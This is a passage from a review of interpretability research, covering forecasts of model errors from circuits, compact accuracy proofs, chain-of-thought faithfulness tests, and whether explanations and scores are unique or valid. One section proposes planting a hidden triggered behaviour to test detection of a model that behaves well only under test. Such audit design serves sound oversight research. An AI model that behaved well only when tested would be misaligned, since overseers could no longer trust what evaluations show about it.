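For lists without stray brackets, this rule works only between 15 and 28 tokens. A single bracket passes the threshold in a shorter text, and two brackets fall short of it in a longer one.

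Both failures in the table occurred in the real model. Long nested lists made it close one bracket instead of two, even with no parts removed, and the errors varied with the strength of the averaged signal. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets made it close a flat list with two brackets. The simplified account was enough to predict these failures, although it omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that are also in the circuit.

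Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness is not peculiar to sparse models. The failure would also fit with dense models counting brackets the way sparse models do, but many other computations could get worse with length, so it doesn't establish that the two kinds of model use the same circuit.

It is also unclear how much knowing the circuit helped to find these failures. Testers often try longer inputs anyway, so one of them might have found the first failure without knowing the internals. The comment with stray brackets is a less obvious test. No second group searched for failures without knowing the circuit, so it is not known how much sooner that knowledge led to them.

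### Predicting errors on altered prompts

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, compared internal evidence with alternatives for predicting whether an answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right. They tested each method on prompts that differed from those used to develop it. The five tasks were identifying indirect objects, judging whether a price lies between two bounds (PriceTag), recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and following instructions (UnlearnHP). For each task, they made two kinds of altered prompt, for example by adding typing errors or translating the names, and chose alterations that lowered the model's accuracy.

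Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, builds on interchange intervention. It requires an algorithm for the task and the location of its variables in the model's activations, which the researchers found with DAS. In the indirect-object task, one variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. To assess the model's answer to a new prompt, the method copies that variable's activations from the new prompt's run into runs on several older prompts that the model answered correctly. If the model answered the new prompt with the second name, each of these runs should now produce the second name in its own prompt. The score is the fraction of runs that do so. The expected result depends on the model's own answer, so the method doesn't need the correct answer to the new prompt.

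A low score suggests that the model didn't reach its answer by the usual route, and Huang and colleagues expected such answers to be wrong more often. They compared the method with the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own output) and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives results for one altered setting per task, and the confidence column shows the best of four variants.

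| Task and alteration | Model's confidence | Probe on the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect objects, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, added distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

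Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The advantage depends on the shift, since on familiar PriceTag prompts the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91. When the currency format changed, the probe's score fell by 0.33 and the simulation's by 0.05. The probe had evidently learned something that correlated with correct answers on the familiar prompts but had little to do with how the model reached them.

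The method was weaker where the researchers knew less about the computation. On familiar MMLU questions, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.81 for the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of subjects, from law to abstract algebra, which have little in common beyond the multiple-choice format. Another method needs less computation. It reads the variable's value with a classifier and uses the classifier's confidence, but it scored only 0.60 on familiar RAVEL prompts.

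A variable can also affect the output without helping to predict errors. Some activations in early layers passed the interchange tests almost perfectly but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily on every prompt, including those it gets wrong.

These results are good evidence that causal knowledge can help on unfamiliar inputs, with two reservations. First, the method has to run the model on the new prompt before it can assess the answer, so it detects probable errors, whereas Gao and colleagues forecast them from the mechanism alone. Second, the comparison may overstate the method's advantage. If the method swaps activations into ten older prompts, it needs about ten times the computation of an ordinary answer. A behavioural method could use the same computation to ask the question in ten ways and check whether the answers agree, which would be a harder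 baseline to beat than the probability of a single answer.

### Forecasting a rule from attention patterns

The second study of unfamiliar inputs seems to conflict with the first. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to be properly nested.

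| String | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Type of string |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Familiar |
| (() | No | No | Familiar |
|)( | Yes | No | Unfamiliar |

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings but gave different answers on unfamiliar ones. Some followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A small third group accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis. These models can't have used that shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets half of the incorrect ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut survives from early in training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, a model can do very well on a test and still contain a suppressed rule that determines its answers when the inputs change.

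The researchers used only a model's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow. In a properly nested string, read from left to right, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. In "())(", they do so after the third symbol, so that position is a violation. Some attention heads attended more to violations than to other positions, or the reverse. Models with at least one such head usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. The single-layer models had no such heads, and none learned the nesting rule.

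The obvious explanation is that these heads carry out the rule. To test it, the researchers forced the attention heads to attend equally to all earlier tokens. This had opposite effects on two kinds of model:

- Some models had heads that always attended more to violations. Without the pattern, these models followed the nesting rule less well, as expected.
- Others had heads that attended to violations only if the string ended on one, and otherwise to the remaining positions. Without the pattern, these models followed the nesting rule better.

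The second pattern was much more common on familiar strings, and it predicted the nesting rule about as well as the first did, even though it partly suppresses that rule. Li and colleagues suggest that such heads are either a side effect of learning the rule or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

A related result comes from 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "the dog that can wait will move", a model that moves the main verb's auxiliary produces "will the dog that can wait move?", while a model that moves the first auxiliary begins with "can". The training sentences were consistent with both rules. Models with attention heads that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences were more likely to move it in unfamiliar ones, but removing those heads' attention pattern left the behaviour essentially unchanged.

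The results also give sceptics some support. A quarter of the heads with the second pattern on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on all the unfamiliar ones, so a description of those heads that was correct for familiar strings would have been false for unfamiliar ones. Ablation results also transferred badly. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered.

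Huang and colleagues found that the features a model uses are the most reliable predictors of its errors, whereas Li and colleagues made good forecasts from features that models did not use to carry out the predicted rule. The two results are compatible because the studies predicted different things. Huang and colleagues assessed individual answers from one model and already knew how it usually reached the answer. Li and colleagues compared many models to find out which rule each had learned, and a by-product of learning the rule is enough for that. Passing a causal test is therefore neither necessary for a useful forecast, as the parentheses results show, nor sufficient, as the results from Llama's early layers show.

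Forecasts from by-products are hard to validate for frontier models. Li and colleagues could establish the link only because they could check how hundreds of models behaved on the unfamiliar strings, and nobody has hundreds of independently trained versions of a frontier model. A behavioural tester who thought of trying "())(" and a few similar strings could also have identified each model's rule directly. The training settings, such as the number of layers, also helped predict the rule, although Li and colleagues report that attention patterns improved on predictions from the settings alone.

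### A competition to detect fragile reasoning

Small transformers that judge parentheses are very different from the models people use. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a 2026 competition that aims to find out whether internal evidence can distinguish robust from fragile reasoning in strong mathematical models. The problems come mainly from mathematics olympiads and from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems, and the models are among AIMO's top performers.

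Each test case consists of a problem, a model that solves it and a type of alteration, such as renaming the variables, adding irrelevant information or introducing typing errors. The entrant's program must predict whether the model will still be right after the alteration. A case counts as fragile if the model fails on most of the altered versions. Mathematicians wrote each solution as a short program whose inputs can vary, so that many versions could be produced. Renaming the variables lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on one problem from 60% to 20%, and rephrasing lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on another from 100% to 60%.

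The organisers planned 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for the final test. With at least eight models, that makes about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. The score is the share of cases that a program classifies correctly. Programs may use weights, activations, output probabilities or any other statistics of the model's behaviour, so internal and behavioural methods can be compared on the same cases.

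The only scores published so far are for the competition organisers' own baselines, tested on one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the model's activations was right in 58.4% of cases, give or take 7.5 points, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right in 69.2%, give or take about 10 points. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier did better with a less detailed signal, although the margins of error overlap. The organisers expect that a model's behaviour on the original problem will usually not be enough, but acknowledge that this is an assumption. The competition's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists a final deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop on 11 December.

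A program could score well by learning which models tend to be robust and ignoring how they solved the problem at hand, because the public data cover every type of model in the final test. Suppose half the models are robust on 80% of problems and the other half on 20%. A program that used only the model's identity would be right 80% of the time. Štefánik and colleagues plan to report the results for each model separately, which should reveal this shortcut.

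### Proving accuracy from an explanation

All these forecasts can turn out wrong. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used an understanding of a model's weights to prove a lower bound on its accuracy across all inputs in a defined set. They score the understanding by the proof's length and by how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

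Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models do this by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the others, by about 3.4. Given 12, 25, 40 and 41, such a model puts about 77% of its attention on 41, 23% on 40 and almost none on the others, so copying gives 41 the highest score.

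A proof that ignores the explanation has to run the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, while one that uses it can treat many sequences together. For example, if attention depends only on the sizes of the numbers, the proof can ignore their order. The table shows the estimated number of arithmetic operations in three kinds of proof and the accuracy each guarantees, averaged over the models.

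| How the proof treats the model | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Separates its three internal paths and checks each one | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also uses the account of how attention and copying work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 points lower. The third is another 16 times shorter, but the accuracy it guarantees is a further 25 points lower. Some proofs as short as the third guaranteed an accuracy of practically zero.

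The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and 16 unexplained terms can each shift the lead by 0.5 in either direction. If the directions are unrelated, the total shift is typically about 2, and the model is nearly always right. But all 16 terms could reduce the lead, by 8 in total, so the proof can't establish that the answer is correct. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of small, patternless errors as a key obstacle to the method. They also found that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding, and that explanations closer to the model's actual computation give tighter guarantees.

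*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes compact proofs as a general test of causal explanations, including those from other methods. A program takes the model's weights and the explanation and returns a minimum accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach. A tighter guarantee indicates a more accurate explanation, and a proof that takes less computation indicates a simpler one.

Compact proofs are the most direct example of using knowledge of a model's internals to predict its behaviour on untested inputs. However, ordinary testing estimates average accuracy very well. A sample of 10,000 random sequences would put these models' accuracy at 99.9%, to within about a tenth of a percentage point, with 95% confidence, which is far more informative than a guarantee of 70%. A proof is more useful when rare failures matter, because a sample could easily miss an error that occurs once in a million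 sequences. But a guarantee of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million sequences, so it cannot rule out such an error either. The guarantee also covers only sequences of four numbers in the stated range. For a language model, researchers would first have to define the set of inputs and what counts as a correct answer.

### Removing a reasoning step from the weights

A model's written reasoning could also help predict its behaviour, if it reflects what the model relies on. Researchers can test whether it does by planting hints in the prompt and observing the output. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek et al., 2025) instead tests this by changing the model's weights.

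Suppose a model answers "no" to "could a salmon live in the Dead Sea?", and one step of its reasoning is that the Dead Sea is too salty for fish. The researchers train the model to make this step less likely, with a constraint that discourages other changes. They then ask the original and altered models to answer without reasoning. If the answer changes to "yes", the model probably relied on the information in that step. The strict version of the score counts a chain of reasoning as faithful if removing at least one step in this way changes the answer. The graded version measures how much removing each step lowers the probability of the original answer, for example by 0.3 if the probability of "no" falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

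An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because the training may have failed to remove the knowledge, the model may have had another valid way to reach the answer, or the reasoning may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the share of answers that change as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided the changes come from the removal and not from accidental damage to the model. This condition is important for the strict score. If each removal had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a ten-step chain would have about a 40% chance of passing by accident (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

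*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the method to reasoning that a planted-hint test had classified as unfaithful. The two tests can disagree because reasoning that never mentions a hint may still include a step that the answer depends on. The paper also notes that the method works only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. This excludes questions where writing out the reasoning changes the answer, although the text may matter most for those questions.

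The test connects the model's stated reasons to its weights, but only for questions the model has already answered. To forecast behaviour, a researcher would have to use the step about salt to predict the model's answers to new questions, such as whether trout could live there, and then check the predictions.

### Comparing forecasts made in advance

The dispute persists partly because few experiments compare knowledge of a model's internals with knowledge of its behaviour on equal terms. Gao and colleagues made a successful forecast but did not compare it with one based on behaviour alone. Huang and colleagues did make such a comparison, though not with the strongest behavioural methods available. A more decisive experiment would give two teams the same model, time and computing budget. One team could only send inputs and read outputs, while the other could also inspect the weights and activations.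 A third party would choose new inputs, and both teams would register their forecasts before anyone ran the model on those inputs.

The forecasts should be probabilities, so that justified confidence can earn a better score. One suitable score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a failure counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose the model fails on 20 of 100 new inputs. A behavioural team that knows the overall failure rate, but not which inputs are riskier, gives each input a 20% chance of failure and scores 0.16. The team with access to the internals gives 20 inputs a 70% chance of failure and the other 80 a 7.5% chance. If 14 of the 20 and 6 of the 80 fail, it scores about 0.10. Since both teams can query the model, the difference between their scores measures what access to the internals added.

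The outcome would depend largely on the choice of inputs. If the inputs resemble ones the behavioural team could easily try, that team should do well, and inspecting the internals may be wasted effort. Inputs that neither team could anticipate would better test the claim that knowledge of the internals predicts behaviour beyond the inputs already tried. To test whether the teams can detect a model that behaves well only under test, the third party would have to plant a hidden behaviour and keep its trigger secret from both teams. Success would still leave some doubt, because a planted behaviour may be easier to find inside a model than one that arose in ordinary training.

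## Whether a model has one correct internal explanation

A correct forecast does not establish how a model works, because a different explanation might have led to the same forecast. Statisticians face a similar problem when data cannot determine the value they want. If a scale shows that two parcels together weigh 10 kilograms, the total is identifiable but the separate weights are not. They could be 3 and 7 or 5 and 5, for example, and weighing the pair again more precisely would not determine them.

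An explanation of a model is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests. If incompatible explanations all get perfect scores, finding one of them does not show that a researcher has understood the model.

Two explanations can differ and still be compatible, for example when one describes a model's goal and the other its steps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, count explanations as incompatible only if they cover the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but give different algorithms or place the algorithm in different parts of the network.

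### The case for a single explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that trained networks contain explanations for researchers to discover. On their Explanatory View, a network that does well on new data must have learned regularities in its training data, unlike one that has merely memorised random data. These regularities take the form of structure inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal description of this structure, and of how it produces the network's behaviour, the "ur-explanation". They argue that it is unique, though they accept that it may sometimes consist of memorised answers or faulty rules of thumb.

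They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the model's activations on inputs from a stated distribution. Under this second standard, the two networks that compute absolute values by different steps need different explanations, even though their outputs are identical.

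Applying the definition is harder because an explanation contains values such as "plural" or "carry the 1", while a layer contains thousands of numbers. Researchers need a map that translates one into the other, and much of the dispute about uniqueness is about which maps to allow.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues tested uniqueness on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can produce XOR in several ways:

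| Inputs A, B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "A or B" and "A and B", then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then outputs 1 if either is true. The two algorithms give the same output for every input but compute different intermediate values.

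The researchers looked for explanations with both of the field's main strategies:

- *Where-then-what* finds a circuit and then interprets it. The researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate. The labels had to be consistent, so that translating a neuron's activation into 0 or 1 gave the same result as applying the gate to the translated values of the neuron's inputs.
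- *What-then-where* states an algorithm and then locates it. The researchers looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the algorithm's variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

The where-then-what strategy produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. For the other strategy, the researchers tried only two algorithms, although they had listed 56 formulas for XOR. They found perfect locations for both, 159 in total. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another.

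One circuit can have many interpretations because the labels depend on which activations the researcher counts as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, A and B, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and "A and B" if the cut-off is between 1 and 2. Both labels can be consistent if other neurons supply the information that each one leaves out.

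As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect locations from 8 to 3,700. These figures are too low, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and choosing only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

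Training a network to compute more logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Language models use the same neurons for many tasks, so they might have fewer explanations for each task than these networks do. The experiments are too small to show whether this is true.

The disagreement may also be smaller than the count of 85 circuits implies, because redundant mechanisms in the same network each count as a separate circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to also justify leaving out the rest of the network. This could eliminate many of the circuits, but it would still leave hundreds of interpretations of the same circuit.

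Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different circuits also pass in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but carry out the same function. If so, researchers might disagree about where a computation happens and still agree about what it is. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, found that its own alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, so uniqueness may depend on the input as well as the model.

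### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined the maps that researchers use to locate an algorithm's variables. An alignment map is a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of coordinates. An interchange intervention then swaps some of these coordinates, and the reverse function converts the result back into activations. DAS normally allows only rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

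1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Each layer has different activations for different inputs, so it loses no information about the input.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result is possible because the map can act as a lookup table. The activations identify the input, so they contain enough information to compute the algorithm's variables. A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces. The map can convert this combination into whatever activations make the network give the answer that the algorithm predicts, in which case the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

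Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable for language models, although the third can fail in theory. The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, so they also checked whether one could be learned. They tested this on the task of identifying indirect objects, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With flexible, non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly 100% before then. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely.

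Flexible maps also removed evidence about where a computation happens. In a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation (both "same" or both "different"), linear maps worked much better in the first layer than in the third, suggesting that the relevant variables were easier to find early in the network. The more flexible non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer.

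The learned maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from training. A map that had found a general variable for the order of the names should have worked on those names too. Testing on new names, as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does, is therefore a much stronger check than testing on new sentences alone.

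### Restricting the maps

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps between the network and the algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps, and they give reasons to take linear maps seriously. In a network trained on the task with pairs of objects, rotating the activations revealed the expected algorithm, although no grouping of individual neurons did. Later parts of a network can also easily use information that is stored linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a variable non-linearly, but some small recurrent networks do.

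The non-linear representation dilemma is that researchers can find algorithms a network does not use if they allow flexible maps, but can miss variables it does use if they allow only linear ones. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, they advise researchers to examine how accuracy changes with the map's complexity.

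Even linear maps can produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a map can connect two directions that the model itself does not connect. Suppose a model has one activation for the gender of a sentence's subject and another for its grammatical number. The model writes "are" if the number activation is positive and "is" if it is negative, and gender has no effect on the verb. A researcher tests the false claim that feminine subjects take plural verbs, using a map with two coordinates. The first is the gender activation, and the second is the number activation minus the gender activation.

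| Activations | Gender | Number | Number minus gender | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| "The woman" | 1 | −1 | −2 | is |
| "The man", with gender copied from "the woman" | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |
| "The woman", with gender copied from "the man" | −1 | −3 | −2 | is |

The swap changes gender but keeps number minus gender fixed, so number must change too. Both swaps give the verb that the false claim predicts. In this example, a rotation could raise the number activation for "the man" only from −1 to 0, which is not enough to make the verb plural. But the researchers also prove that rotations can create false matches under stricter conditions.

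They found such a match between gender and verb number in Pythia-1b, using a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates. The same kind of map also scored highly for the carried 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, which rotations had not located well. This claim was plausible, so a researcher could easily have accepted the high score as a discovery. But removing the two directions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests that the model hardly relied on them. The researchers could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10.

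Removing a feature is not a conclusive test, because other parts of the model may compensate. A second test is whether a single direction both distinguishes the inputs and changes the output. One direction could do both for a genuine feature, the grammatical number of a subject, but for the false match and the carried 1, the direction that distinguished the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. Together, these tests can reveal a feature that controls the output during an experiment but plays no part in the model's normal computation.

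### When two explanations count as the same

Counting explanations requires a rule for when two are the same, because some differences between them do not matter. The simplest rule compares outputs. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, call two weight settings behaviourally equivalent if they produce the same predictions. All the weight settings that share one behaviour form an equivalence class, or fibre.

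These classes are enormous, even counting only settings that differ in the order of the hidden neurons. A layer with 3,072 neurons has 3,072! orders, a number with more than 9,000 digits.

Behavioural equivalence is too broad for functional interpretability, because it also groups together networks that reach the same answers by different steps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, proposes a narrower rule. Two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every model, so Sun and Toneva estimate the answer with a score called congruity:

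1. Take two models and make a variant of each by changing parts outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged.
2. Measure how well a linear function can predict one model's activations from another's, in both directions. Better predictions mean that the models are closer.
3. For each model, check whether it is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model.
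4. Repeat this for *n* rounds and count the number of times, *s*, that the answer is yes.

congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

If the two models share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant than to the other model in about half the comparisons. In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons, so *s* should be about 100 and congruity about 1. If a model is closer to its own variant in 190 of the 200 comparisons, congruity is 0.1. But congruity can also be 1 when the models differ. If the first model is always closer to its own variant and the second never is, *s* is still 100.

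Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on transformers with known algorithms, which decided whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sorted the list and two that counted its entries, and made 100 models for each. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

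They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on identifying indirect objects. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 among the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models and 0.13 between the two families, although two pairs from different families scored higher than expected. If such results are reliable, researchers could interpret a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

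A third test compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar. This fits what Sun and Toneva expected, but they had no known answer to check it against.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, large differences between two models' activations rule out equivalent interpretations. Similar activations are weaker evidence, because they support equivalence only if each interpretation is specific enough that the models implementing it resemble one another.

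Researchers can measure congruity without describing either model's algorithm, but they need a circuit, because they make the variants by changing everything outside it. If several circuits qualify for the same task, the choice between them could affect the score. Congruity also cannot show that an explanation is correct. A researcher who has misunderstood the smaller Pythia model will repeat the mistake when applying the explanation to the larger one.

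### Which uses need a unique explanation

A pragmatic reply to these results is that an explanation need not be unique if it is useful. On this view, which Méloux and colleagues describe, researchers should judge an explanation by whether it helps them predict and control a model. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different basic entities but make the same predictions. When critics argued that DAS interventions could activate pathways a model does not normally use, the method's supporters similarly replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the model.

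This is a good answer for some purposes. Gao and colleagues used their account of bracket counting to predict that long nested lists would cause errors. A different account that predicted the same errors would have been just as useful for finding them. Likewise, an engineer who wants to change a model's tone needs an edit that works on new text without side effects, and can test the edit directly.

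The pragmatic reply is weaker when the explanation has to apply beyond the tested inputs. The two XOR algorithms agree on every input, but other explanations may agree only on the inputs that researchers have tried, so nobody knows which prediction to trust on the rest. Researchers can look for an input on which the explanations disagree and test it, but they will not know to do this if they stop at the first explanation that scores perfectly.

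Other uses depend on excluding alternatives:

- *Evidence about a decision.* Suppose a lender presents a circuit to show that its model did not use an applicant's sex. If an equally defensible analysis finds a circuit that did use it, the first circuit settles nothing. *Explanation Multiplicity* examines this kind of use, in which someone files an explanation as evidence, and concludes that circuit-level evidence does not survive defensible changes to the analysis.
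- *Claims that a mechanism is absent.* A harmless explanation that passes every test does not rule out a harmful mechanism, because both could be present or could fit the same results.
- *Claims about which algorithm a model learned.* If the data fit two algorithms, a researcher cannot use the success of one to conclude that training produced it.
- *Comparisons between versions of a model.* A different explanation after retraining may mean that the computation changed, or only that the search found another of the many explanations that fit.

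None of these uses requires an explanation that is unique at the level of individual weights. The lender's evidence would hold if every acceptable explanation showed that sex played no part, even if the explanations differed on which neurons did the calculation. Researchers could therefore report whether all acceptable explanations support the same conclusion, which is a weaker requirement than there being only one acceptable explanation.

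## Whether the scores measure understanding and agree with one another

Even without a unique explanation, researchers could agree on a score for how interpretable a model is. People who design psychological tests check whether a score is stable when the measurement is repeated, whether there is evidence that it reflects the intended quality (its validity), and whether it agrees with other measures of the same quality. An interpretability score can be stable without being valid, like a ruler with its markings too close together, which gives the same wrong length every time.

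### How much the procedure changes the score

In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights, a language model writes short descriptions of when a weight matters. They repeated the test with Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The share of weights that passed differed by up to about 30 percentage points between these models, and stronger models found more descriptions that passed. By comparison, the most and least interpretable of the four networks in the main experiment differed by only 25 points on the text used to write the descriptions.

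All four language models ranked the networks in the same order, so comparing networks within one study is fairly safe. But the difference between a rate of 30% in one study and 15% in another could be due entirely to the choice of language model.

The number of attempts also matters because the procedure keeps the best description. If each attempt had a 3% chance of passing, at least one would pass 14% of the time with five attempts and 95% of the time with 100. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim varied the number from 1 to 150, the rates for the sparse networks rose and levelled off at around 100 attempts, while those for the dense networks stayed low. They plotted part of the comparison between language models at only five attempts, so more attempts might close some of the 30-point gap.

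Raising the pass mark lowers every rate but does not change their order. Longer descriptions do not explain the order either, since the typical description was 229 characters long for Pythia-70m, the network with the lowest rate, and 162 for the sparse story model.

Sampling error makes the order of the dense networks less certain than that of the sparse ones. The sparse networks had robust rates of 15.0% and 9.6%, with standard errors of 1.7 and 1.1 points. The gap of 5.4 points is 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to which weights the researchers happened to sample. The dense networks had rates of 1.5% and 0.4%, and the gap between them is only 1.6 times its standard error.

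A weight's score is least stable when removing the weight barely raises the loss, because the formula divides by that rise. Suppose each measurement of the loss could be wrong by 0.000001. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0001, an error of that size changes the score by about 0.01. If removing it raises the loss by only 0.000001, the same error could change the score by 1, which is the difference between no explanation and a perfect one.

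Scores for features also depend on the test text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on randomly selected text than on a mixture that includes the passages that activate the features most strongly. The autoencoder's features still scored higher than the alternatives, so the choice of text again changed the values more than the ranking.

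### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested validity by scoring networks that had little or nothing to explain. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each:

- every weight replaced by a random number, with the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix
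- the same, except that the tables for converting tokens to activations and activations to predictions kept their trained values
- the model as it was before its first training step

None of these versions can predict text. As a control, the researchers also gave the trained model a new random representation for each occurrence of a token, so it had no consistent way to recognise any word.

The language model Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. It then judged whether the words highlighted in passages were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that a correct highlight ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

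In the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. In the smallest model, the trained version had a clearer advantage. A reader could not tell from the large model's average score alone whether it had been trained.

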